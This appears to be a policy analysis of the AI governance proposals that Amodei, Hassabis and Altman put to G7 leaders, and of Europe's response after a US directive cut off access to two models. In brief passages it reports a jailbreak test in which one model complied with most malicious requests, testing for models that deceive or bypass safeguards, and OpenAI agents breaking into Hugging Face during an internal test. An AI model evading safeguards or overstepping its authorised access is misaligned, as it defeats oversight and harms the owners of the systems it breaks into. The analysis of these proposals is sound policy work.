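Macron's platform had a date and a more ambitious purpose, but the research group assesses only commitments in the leaders' official documents. The group's scores could not show whether the other leaders kept a promise made at a press conference.

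## The case for a coalition led by the United States

The leaders did not specify in their statements how democracies should cooperate on frontier models. Amodei and Hassabis were more specific and, according to CNBC's sources, jointly called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules. Their written proposals differ, however. Amodei wants democracies to share technology with one another and keep it from China, while Hassabis wants an American testing body whose standards other countries could later adopt.

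### Amodei's coalition

At the lunch, Amodei called for countries to cooperate on structured access to frontier models and on trade in chips and critical components that excluded China, according to one of The Next Web's anonymous sources. He also wanted them to work together on the risks of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence.

Amodei's best-known line was an appeal to "resist the temptation to splinter". He told the leaders that he sympathised with efforts to keep AI out of the wrong hands but that democracies should come together, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei tells G7 to 'resist temptation to splinter' over AI*, a summary of a Financial Times report. This was tactful five days after the June 12 directive, because he accepted Washington's aim while hinting that allies should not be shut out.

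Amodei gave a fuller version in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published shortly before the summit. He called on democracies to form a "global coalition" whose members would freely share chips and the machines that make them, and work together to deny both to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against AI-enabled attacks and reject the use of AI for repression. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would. Until then, he wanted to make membership as attractive as possible "and the costs of remaining outside it clear".

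In the essay, Amodei describes "coordination among sovereign states", each with full authority over its own affairs, and does not put the United States in charge. The claim that he wanted American leadership comes from accounts of the lunch, though his safety rules are written mainly for US law. He compares them to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an unsafe aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block any model that failed.

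### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis was more explicit about who should lead. He asked the leaders for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally work closely with "the international democratic community". He published the details about four weeks later in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

He would base the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private organization that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. The AI body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceived people or tried to bypass its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable,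 a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. If the dangers grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

Hassabis believes that AI with all the cognitive abilities of a human is "probably only a few short years away", and that commercial and geopolitical competition is pushing developers to advance their systems faster than they can understand them. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he called today's AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots". He said that within 18 months, open-source models that no government could control might have the same capabilities and pose much graver biological and nuclear threats. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so testing is useful only if it starts before release. Hassabis hoped to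 have the watchdog running by the end of 2026.

| | Amodei | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | A government agency, or private testers it authorises | An industry-funded body under federal oversight |
| When tests become compulsory | From the start | After a voluntary period |
| Role of other democracies | Members of the coalition | Close partners of an American body |
| Treatment of China | No advanced chips; membership possible if it met the standards | The same tests for its frontier models as for anyone else's |

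### Support from Altman and Carney

Altman backed Amodei's appeal, according to National Technology News and Financial News' *Anthropic CEO Tells G7 Leaders to Resist the Temptation of AI Fragmentation* (2026), which both draw on the same Financial Times report. Manthorpe, however, reports that Altman rejected Amodei's call for democracies to control access. Altman probably agreed that democracies should stay together but wanted fewer limits on who could use the models. He had his own proposal for an international forum.

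Altman also said that every country in the room should get cyber defence tools. The offer was generous, because the 12 countries at the table included Egypt, which is not a democracy. It also served OpenAI's commercial interests, since the company had begun offering a model called GPT-5.5 Cyber to vetted security teams the month before. Because such tools can help attackers too, the offer would still need rules about who could use them and how.

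Carney's support is less certain. CNBC's sources said only that he agreed the United States could lead. OpenAI's Chris Lehane similarly said that leaders from other countries acknowledged the United States "certainly could play the lead role" in setting standards. Carney may have accepted that the United States is able to lead without committing Canada to follow, and Canada's own summary of the summit stressed AI sovereignty.

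### The argument for American leadership

The case has four parts: the risks cross borders, most leading Western developers are American, conflicting rules would weaken democracies, and authoritarian states must not lead.

The claim about borders is the easiest to defend. Software is much the same everywhere, so a flaw in a web browser exposes people in Nairobi as well as Paris. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, access to the Mythos preview helped the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The fixes benefited users in every country, who would all have been at risk if attackers had found the bugs first. Amodei expects biological dangers to follow, and a disease would spread regardless of which country's model helped design it.

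The United States also dominates the AI industry. The United States and China control 90% of the world's computing power, and nearly 80% of the AI companies founded in the G7 in 2025 were American, according to Stanford figures in Fortune (2026). The number of new companies is weak evidence about frontier models, because only a few firms can afford to build them, but all three frontier laboratories at the lunch were American or American-owned. Altman told the leaders that OpenAI was American and would obey American law, according to Axios. Any system of rules would therefore need the US government's cooperation, though this does not mean that the US government should write the rules.

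The evidence that conflicting rules weaken democracies is mixed. Amodei argues that coordinated rules would work better and burden companies less, and that regulators could learn from one another. Neither Amodei nor Hassabis gives an example of a dangerous model that escaped detection because two democracies had different tests. Companies that sell worldwide also have an interest in satisfying fewer regulators. Duplicate testing can also be useful, since a second group may find problems the first missed.

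The argument is much stronger for chips. Anthropic lists companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States that are all needed to make advanced chips, so no single country can fully control the supply. The company also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. US law covers the sale of the chips but not their remote use. Washington would need other governments' help to close such gaps, so it has its own reason to want a coalition.

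Amodei opposes authoritarian leadership in AI because of the risks of both war and repression. He imagines powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with tens of millions of them working on weapons, military strategy and intelligence. He writes that a country three years behind might be like a medieval army facing Second World War marines. Rulers have always needed many people to watch and punish their opponents, and some of those people refuse. Anthropic fears that AI could remove this limit on repression.

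Anthropic adds that a close race would make developers on both sides less careful. It points out that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common jailbreaking method, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and accuses them of copying its work, so it has a commercial interest in restricting them. Still, the test result is a good reason to worry about a model with weak safeguards becoming as capable as Mythos.

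Together, these points make a good case for democracies to coordinate, with the United States closely involved. The case for American leadership depends mostly on speed. Washington already has authority over the main developers and could start testing their models while other governments were still negotiating. That is a considerable advantage if Hassabis is right about the 18-month timeline, but if dangerous capabilities arrive more slowly, countries will have more time to write and agree on rules together.

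### Mensch's warning about standards

Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, was the most openly sceptical company representative. He told POLITICO that the way to "become unassailable in countries other than the United States" was "owning the standards and enforcing them". He summed up the usual American argument as "Trust us—we'll set standards here, and then we'll export them to you."

A developer that helps write a test learns early what the test will measure and can design its next model accordingly. Its foreign competitors find out later and then have to pay to change their models. Compliance is also easier for large companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.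 Critics call the result regulatory capture, meaning that rules meant to restrain an industry end up protecting its biggest firms.

Hassabis's proposal contains several safeguards against this. Models below the frontier would be exempt, independent experts would hold most board seats, and open-source developers would be represented. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. However, the leading laboratories would help design the first tests, and the industry would probably provide most of the money. A company like Mistral would also lose its exemption and face the full process just as its models became good enough to compete with the American ones.

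Mensch has a commercial interest of his own, because Mistral markets itself partly as an alternative to American suppliers. Another European at the lunch, Synthesia's Victor Riparbelli, thought standards would probably have the "highest impact" and were "the most realistic to agree on". The two views are compatible, since Riparbelli was talking about whether to have standards and Mensch about who should own them.

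In his essay, Amodei asks for "compatible standards" rather than a single American standard, which suggests a way to meet the objection. European law already requires companies to evaluate their most capable models, and Britain has its own testing institute. Each jurisdiction could run its own tests and accept the others' results, as long as all the tests measured roughly the same dangers. Developers would avoid repeating tests, and no government could change the requirements for everyone else. This arrangement would take longer to set up than the body Hassabis proposed, and testers would have to share sensitive details about how they had broken a model's safeguards.

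### A leader that had just cut off its allies

The proposal was badly timed, because Amodei and Hassabis were asking other countries to accept American leadership five days after the US government had cut off those countries' access to two models without notice. Euronews (2026) wrote that access to American technology "in the Trump era is no longer a given".

Hassabis responds that the shutdown shows why Washington needs proper rules. He told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call". A standards body with published tests would let developers show that a model was safe, and officials would need to improvise less. They improvised again within weeks, when OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Amodei likewise wants to limit the government's blocking power to the four dangers he lists, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary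 decisions".

These rules would mainly help developers. Neither essay's proposals would require Washington to warn an ally before cutting it off, or to let the ally appeal. In Amodei's essay, members promise to share chips and chipmaking machines, but not frontier models. His call at the lunch for structured access went further, perhaps because the directive had exposed that gap. Even with structured access, users would keep their access only as long as someone continued to approve them. Amodei also proposes that every member keep full authority over its own affairs, which would leave the United States free to issue another such directive.

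A second difficulty is that the United States would have to change its laws to fully meet Amodei's own conditions for membership. Coalition members would need safeguards against AI-powered repression similar to those he recommends for the United States, which include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and an end to the government's freedom to buy Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance. He presents both as changes the country still has to make.

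The offer would be more convincing if Washington made a commitment that its allies could hold it to, such as a notice period or equal treatment for users in countries that applied the agreed safeguards. Without one, governments would be relying on American goodwill, which had just failed them. They might still accept, because a country without a frontier laboratory has few alternatives in the short term, and some influence over American rules may be better than none.

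### Rules that leave out China

The other objection is that the rules would not bind China, the main competitor. Anthropic estimated in May that American models were "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones. Chinese laboratories often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. If democracies keep a dangerous capability behind strict controls, they may gain only a few months before everybody has access to a similar one.

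Hassabis made a related point in January, when he said that a pause in AI development, even one that the whole West adopted, would be "no use unless the whole world agrees" on at least some minimum standards (quoted on the blog New Savanna, 2026). His standards body could in theory test Chinese models too, since he would apply the same rules to frontier models from any country, open or closed. But ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* pointed out that the only incentive he offers foreign developers is access to the American market. That access matters much less to a company that gives its model away than to one that sells subscriptions in the United States.

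Ryan (2026) makes the broadest version of this objection in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*. He agrees with Amodei about the dangers but argues that global risks need global institutions, because inspectors need access wherever the risks are, including in countries the coalition does not trust, and because governments are more likely to obey rules they helped write. He points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, which covered rivals as well as friends. He also notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak cyber defences and health systems that could not cope with an epidemic.

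Ryan admits that inspection has a poor record in some of the fields that matter most. Talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft. He concludes that governments should start designing inspections early. Amodei's supporters could instead conclude that a small group of countries should begin now, because a global agreement might take ten years and then fail.

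The coalition's main tool against China is its control of chips. In January, Amodei compared selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Harvey, 2026, *Anthropic CEO*). Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and notes that executives at Chinese laboratories complain of shortages. It believes tighter controls could extend the American lead to 12–24 months. The company also wants to stop Chinese laboratories from using thousands of fake accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them, a practice known as distillation.

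The figures support the claim that chip controls hurt Chinese developers. But after several years of restrictions those developers were still only months behind, so it is unclear whether the controls can keep them far behind. Anthropic blames smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation, and argues that governments can close these routes. If governments cannot, a coalition would annoy China without gaining much time. Even a two-year lead would only postpone the problem of open models, though it would be enough time to fix a lot of software.

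Excluding China also lets it offer other countries an alternative. On the day of the lunch, its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a global AI cooperation organisation open to all countries, Quartz reported. Countries that Amodei hopes to attract later could join that organisation first, and democracies would then have to compete for members with a rival that demands less of its members.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

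While Amodei was urging democracies to unite against China, the American government was already preparing to talk to Beijing about AI. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two countries agreed in May to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. Former officials told Chow that such talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

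The talks produced their first public results in September, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said the two countries had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's notice of the agreement, used "artificial intelligence" throughout.

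Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The most specific result came from Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that this agreement was not in any written statement from the talks. Chip restrictions remained in dispute, Ng wrote in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The United States had tightened them just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

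In principle, the talks are compatible with the coalition. During the Cold War, the United States had both a military alliance against the Soviet Union and a direct line to Moscow. Two governments can warn each other about a runaway AI system without sharing chips or models. Anthropic supported safety talks with China in its May paper, though it thought they would go best if the United States had a large lead. The talks began without such a lead, but their results were modest, and it is unclear whether a larger lead would have achieved more.

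The two policies would conflict if Washington relaxed its chip controls, which are central to Amodei's plan, in exchange for Chinese concessions on trade or safety. It had not done so at Shenzhen. The talks could also weaken allies' position, because the incident channel connects only Washington and Beijing, and the other G7 countries would depend on one of them to pass on a warning.

Trump's opposition to global AI regulation is a bigger problem for the coalition than the talks are, because Amodei and Hassabis were relying on the United States to persuade other countries to adopt common standards. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

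## The case for an international forum on testing standards

Altman asked the leaders at the lunch for "an international forum for discussion", Newsday reported. He wanted it to agree on standards for testing frontier models, provide impartial analysis of their capabilities and risks, and give governments a place to cooperate. This sounded milder than what Amodei and Hassabis proposed. But two weeks later, Altman published a version in which the United States would lead the forum and countries would follow its rules in return for access to the technology.

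### What the forum would do

Governments need common testing standards because a test's result depends heavily on how the tester runs it. A model that cannot break into a computer system in one hour may manage it in ten, or with better tools. Two governments could therefore test the same model and disagree in good faith about whether it was dangerous. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what testers should disclose so that others can compare their results: which system they tested, what tools it had, how they drew out its abilities, what resources were available and how they checked their findings.

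The dispute over Fable 5 illustrates the case for impartial analysis. Anthropic and US officials disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and other governments had no shared body that could tell them who was right.

The United Nations already does some of this work through its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva that summer, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Altman's forum would add the most if it could examine models before release. Developers are more likely to allow that in a small group than in front of 193 governments.

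At Évian, Altman gave few details about cooperation, but he gave more at the UN Security Council on 23 September. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) says he called for rapid reporting of incidents and for secure channels between governments, technical experts and the operators of infrastructure such as power grids. He also wanted countries to be able to verify each other's compliance, which a discussion forum alone would not allow.

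### Responsibility and liberty

Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He said that technologists have special knowledge about AI but no "special wisdom about humanity", according to The Star. Tests can show that a model helps people write exploits, but not how much risk a country should accept in return for better medicine or faster growth. Altman thinks elected governments should decide that.

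He also worried that governments and companies might use safety as an excuse. Manthorpe quotes him warning that AI's real risks could become "the justification for concentrating power in the hands of the few". He therefore wanted to "err toward human liberty" once guardrails were in place, and to let people everywhere work out for themselves how to use AI.

Without testing standards, officials who cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one may restrict both. Altman warned in a Financial Times article on 1 July that without global safety standards, the only option left would be strict limits on AI, perhaps imposed by each country alone (Altman 2026, Arabic translation, *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع*). The 12 June directive was a limit of this kind.

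OpenAI's own policy papers make the appeal to governments less convincing. Two weeks before the lunch, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) set out a plan for US law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would eventually have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. Its role would be to recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Laboratories like Altman's would therefore keep the most important decision, whether to release a model.

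In OpenAI's defence, the developer would have to publish the test findings and explain how it had responded, so ignoring a serious warning would embarrass the developer and could expose it to lawsuits. OpenAI's position became tougher over the summer. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, on 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules and wanted governments to set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. Lehane did not name an authority that could stop a company that disagreed.

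### How the forum came to resemble the coalition

In his Financial Times article, Altman now described the forum as "US-led" and replaced the venue for cooperation with a promise to make the technology "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He also wanted the forum to act as a check on the laboratories, so that commercial pressure did not push them into an unsafe race.

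OpenAI had supported American leadership before the lunch. *AI in America*, an earlier OpenAI policy paper, proposed a "US-led international coalition" on safety standards, and the company's public policy agenda of 3 June again supported a leading role for Washington (OpenAI, 2026). Axios reported that Lehane told reporters straight after the lunch that the United States would lead the process. However, the remarks to the leaders that OpenAI released from Altman did not call for American leadership. He may have judged that five days after the shutdown was a bad time to ask for it, although Amodei and Hassabis did.

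| | Amodei's coalition | Altman's forum on 17 June | Altman's forum on 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Democracies, then others that meet its standards | "Nations"; Lehane spoke of democratic countries | Countries that follow its rules, perhaps starting with those at Évian |
| Leadership | The United States, according to accounts of the lunch | Unspecified in Altman's remarks; the United States, according to Lehane | The United States |
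| Subject matter | Safety rules, defence, chips and repression | Testing, analysis and cooperation | Testing, analysis, access to models and a check on laboratories |
| Trade | Free trade in chips among members, none with adversaries | Not included | Access to models for members and certified companies |

The clearest remaining difference is over trade in chips. Under Amodei's proposal, members would have to help keep advanced chips from China, whereas Altman left chips out of his forum. That could make it easier for a country such as Brazil, which trades heavily with both powers, to join. OpenAI does not oppose chip restrictions, however. Its June plan for US law asked Washington to strengthen export controls and close loopholes. And although Altman wants everyone on Earth to benefit, OpenAI wanted to limit exports of frontier models to adversary nations in *AI in America*.

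It is less clear whether China could join. Lehane described a space for "the different democratic countries", which would exclude it. But one of Altman's models is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the United States and the Soviet Union both joined in 1957, during the Cold War. He also made his case in a speech to the Security Council, where China and Russia have permanent seats. Two days earlier, OpenAI had published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which has a section headed "The United States should lead". China is unlikely to join on those terms, and without China the forum would have the same gap as the coalition.

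OpenAI has also been inconsistent about how much power an international body should have. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that Altman told the summit in India earlier that year that the world might need "something like an IAEA". In a memo that June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist called for an organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. A forum for discussion is much weaker than either of these, and may have been what Altman thought this group of leaders would accept.

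### Standards as a route to access

After the lunch, Lehane had called standards "an avenue or pathway" to continued access to frontier models. Altman's article proposed specific terms for that access. Countries would become members by following the forum's rules. Companies in member countries would undergo regular audits and, once certified, have dependable access to advanced systems. Axios described this as using access to models and markets "as leverage for compliance". The proposal resembles the nuclear bargain, in which countries accept inspections in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology.

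This could be a real improvement for a bank in Milan, which would know in advance what it had to do to keep a model that protects its systems. If Washington cut the bank off anyway, the Italian government could point to the passed audit to show that the decision was arbitrary.

The bank could still lose access overnight. The forum's rules would bind the users of American models, but Altman's proposal would not stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter like the one Anthropic received. A US-led forum might also give Washington a large say in whether a country had followed the rules. Lehane also described a narrower group who should get the tools than Altman did. On 15 July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) listed government, critical infrastructure, "allies, and trusted partners".

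### Carney's comparison with the Financial Stability Board

Semafor had reported Carney's comparison with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), and Canada later developed the comparison into an idea for a "technology stability board". The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Brazil, created the FSB in 2009 after the financial crisis. It replaced a smaller forum that the G7 had set up ten years earlier. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories and the European Union, as well as bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, but no commercial banks.

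The FSB's members agree on standards by consensus and put them into their own laws. The FSB has no founding treaty and cannot fine anyone, but its members agree to let one another check the results. In a peer review, officials from other members study how a country regulates part of its financial system, question its authorities and draft recommendations. The members discuss the draft, and the FSB publishes the final report. The country's finance minister then has to explain any serious weakness to investors and parliament.

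This method has produced results. Since 2011 the FSB has published an annual list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. It also persuaded governments to draw up plans for closing such banks without a taxpayer rescue. But when Credit Suisse, one of the banks on the list, collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities set aside their plan, which the FSB had helped to write but could not enforce, and arranged a takeover by UBS with state support. In a peer review the following year, the FSB recommended stronger powers for the Swiss regulator.

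The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an encouraging precedent for AI because China and Russia are both members, which shows that rivals can share technical standards without trusting each other much. The comparison is weaker because every FSB member already had regulators with legal power over its own banks, whereas few countries have a frontier developer to regulate. Among the countries at Évian, a peer review of how governments supervise frontier laboratories would mostly be a review of the United States. Washington would have to accept public criticism from governments that depend on American companies.

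### A worked example

Suppose a Californian company has trained a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them. Altman has not published a procedure for such a case, but his proposal and OpenAI's papers suggest roughly the following steps.

1. The company's own tests show that the model exceeds the forum's threshold for dangerous hacking skills. It notifies CAISI before releasing the model.
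2. CAISI runs the agreed test. It might give the model 50 programs with hidden flaws, a fixed set of tools and eight hours for each program, then count the working exploits. It repeats the test with the safeguards switched on, and specialists try to get round them.
3. Britain's AI Security Institute repeats part of the test. If its results differ, the two institutes compare their tools and methods to find out why.
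4. The forum's experts compare the results with those of models already on the market. If older models can write most of the same exploits, holding this one back will protect few people.
5. The experts recommend a staged release. Software makers and the operators of hospitals, banks and power grids in member countries get the model first and have, say, 60 days to repair what it finds. The public version follows with safeguards.
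6. After the release, anyone who discovers a jailbreak reports it through a secure channel. The institutes test how much it unlocks and tell all the members at the same time.

This process would have helped most with the Amazon finding. Two government institutes could have checked within days Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same as Fable 5. Officials could still have ordered a shutdown while they waited for the results, but they would have had an accepted way to decide whether to lift it.

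The forum would face a difficult choice about how much to share, because a detailed account of how testers broke a model's safeguards would also show attackers how to do it. The institutes could share much more if only close allies belonged. If China and Russia were members, the institutes would probably circulate only summaries, so a wider membership might make the warnings less useful.

Testing before release would also miss dangers that arise earlier, while the public has no access to a model. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during an internal test, as Stanciuc noted. OpenAI had acknowledged this kind of risk in June, when it proposed that independent assessors also examine powerful models in use inside laboratories. By September it wanted international standards to cover AI systems that improve themselves, according to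 The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026).

### The argument for binding standards

Two weeks after the lunch, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that the leaders should accept the companies' offer but change its terms so that governments and civil society help write the standards and companies must follow them. If compliance is voluntary, it said, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

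Brookings also proposed adding standards for how companies behave, with audits to check compliance. For example, a company that controls scarce computing power might have to let smaller developers use it. Brookings argued that purely technical standards would spare companies the cost of conflicting national rules and let governments appear to be acting while companies carried on much as before. Google and Meta, which both had representatives at the lunch, give money to Brookings, but this argument goes against their commercial interests.

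Brookings offered two precedents. One is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 established in 1989 to fight money laundering. Governments later added terrorist financing to its work. Assessors from other countries inspect each member's laws and how well they work, and FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on public lists. FATF cannot punish those countries itself, but foreign banks check their payments more closely or refuse to handle them, so governments work hard to get off the lists.

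The other precedent is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of rich countries, founded it in 1974, after the failure of a German bank disrupted payments abroad. Brookings wrongly credits G7 leaders with creating it after the 2008 crisis. Basel III, the committee's third set of rules on how much capital banks must hold, followed that crisis. The correct date weakens the precedent because the committee took until 1988 to agree on its first capital standard, while Hassabis thought dangerous open-source models might be only 18 months away.

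Basel standards are also less binding than Brookings implies. They have no legal force until each country puts them into its own law, and countries do not always do so faithfully. In 2014 the Basel Committee found the European Union's version of Basel III "materially non-compliant", and the EU kept exemptions that the committee had criticised. The United States, the EU and Britain all missed the January 2023 deadline for the final parts of Basel III.

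Both precedents therefore combine a voluntary agreement between countries with compulsory rules within each country. AI standards could work the same way. Governments could agree on tests without a treaty, then each require its own developers to pass them. This would meet much of Brookings' demand for enforcement, but only if the United States passed such a law, since most of the leading developers are American.

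FATF's experience suggests that it would be hard to pressure Washington to do so. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest rating for failing to make companies reveal their real owners, but FATF did not put the country on a public list. Banks could hardly shun the world's largest financial centre. In AI, the obvious penalty for breaking the rules is losing access to American models, which would deter almost every country except the United States.

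The precedents give less support to the demand to involve civil society. Governments, central banks and regulators run FATF and the Basel Committee, and outside groups mainly comment on drafts. Outside groups would still be valuable in AI, where companies know far more than most governments and might otherwise choose which dangers to measure. These groups could help decide which harms the tests should cover without seeing the details of working exploits. Altman's proposal could include them, since he wanted independent technical experts and others to sit alongside government representatives.

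### The case for starting with voluntary standards

Many governments would probably refuse anything stronger. The leaders at Évian could not agree on a text that promised common tests, and the Trump administration had repeatedly called for light regulation. A treaty that the United States rejected would not cover the main developers, but if they followed a voluntary standard, their test results would at least be comparable.

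OpenAI says its voluntary testing agreements with CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute led to "concrete improvements" in its systems. Lehane wanted the laboratories to start on common standards "with or without government support", as a complement to law. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the body was modelled on the American regulator of stockbrokers, which Hassabis had also chosen as a model in July.

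Voluntary standards are weakest when companies have the most to lose by following them. SiliconANGLE pointed out that inspectors can examine an aircraft or a nuclear plant, but that outsiders can see little of what happens in the data centres where companies train frontier models. A laboratory could skip a test or hide a bad result, and other countries might not find out until someone misused the model. The temptation would be greatest for a company that had fallen behind its competitors, and a voluntary body could do little more than expel it.

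## The European case for shared access and home-grown AI

Agreed tests could make American models safer to share, but they would not stop Washington from cutting other countries off again. European governments and Canada therefore wanted dependable access to the best American models, and their own AI in case that access failed. Bitter concluded after the summit that the other G7 members intended to pursue both and would not give up one to get the other.

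The shutdown had made home-grown AI seem urgent. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Osmonbekov that the other six G7 countries were "quite annoyed and upset" (*‘Making China the elephant in the room’*, 2026). France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said, "We cannot rely on the goodwill of certain partners" (ICTbusiness, *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*). In the French parliament, the deputy Paul Midy asked how people would react if they learned that France's nuclear deterrent depended on a decision by Trump (Assemblée nationale, *Accès à Fable 5*).

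Midy's comparison overstates the immediate harm. Fable 5 had been available for three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working, so few European organisations could have come to depend on it. His warning about the future was more convincing, because a later order could cover models that hospitals and banks had used for years.

### Macron's plea and his insurance policy

Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, Newsday reported. But he objected that the order treated allies like adversaries. Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026) gives a longer, slightly milder version of his "strictly nationalist" remark, in which he called the order nationalist only in some respects.

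He also made a commercial argument, probably meant for Trump, that American AI companies could lose value if they abruptly cut off access. A bank, for example, will hesitate to build its fraud checks around a model it could suddenly lose. It may pay for a backup or choose a weaker model from a supplier it trusts more.

The threat to buy elsewhere works only if customers have an alternative. A European customer who left Anthropic in June 2026 would probably have gone to OpenAI or Google, whose models the US government could restrict in the same way. Macron also promised that France would increase funding for its own AI industry so that it would not fall behind if international cooperation broke down. A good French model would protect France in a crisis and make his warning to American companies more believable.

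In the meantime, Macron wanted government agencies to cooperate on security and cybersecurity. He had discussed with Amodei how to restore European access and planned separate meetings with OpenAI and Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The companies alone could offer him little, because the Commerce Department decided who got a licence. Stargardter (2026) reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that he still expected progress within weeks. Fable 5 returned two weeks later, though Anthropic's repairs and its own talks with the department probably mattered more than Macron's plea.

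### Why the Commission avoided a quarrel

Von der Leyen made a gentler case, based on mutual interest. She argued that Europe and the United States use each other's technology and together make up 70% of the world market, so both gain if their citizens and companies can safely use the best models. She wanted G7 countries to share information and have independent bodies evaluate models before release. She also wanted Europe to build its own AI future with trusted partners.

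"We test planes before flying them," she said at the lunch, according to Reuters. The comparison suits her argument, because American and European aviation regulators accept much of each other's safety work while each keeps its own authority. The June 12 directive was unusual by this standard, since a regulator that finds a dangerous fault in an aircraft grounds it for everyone, regardless of the passengers' nationality.

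Von der Leyen did not press that point. She praised American efforts to make companies act responsibly, and POLITICO wrote that the EU "steered clear of making a fuss" about losing access. The EU had good reasons for restraint. European law already requires companies to test their most capable models, so the Commission could hardly object to a government taking a model's dangers seriously. Discussions about restoring access were also under way, and a public row might have ended them.

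The Commission was also worried about trade. According to *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (Blancato, 2026), a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, the Commission had just proposed laws to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology but had left out an explicit "Buy European" rule to avoid American retaliation. Washington was already pressing the EU to weaken its digital rules. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz held a similar view to von der Leyen's. DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) reported him saying that Europe needed to engage with Washington so that all countries could benefit from AI.

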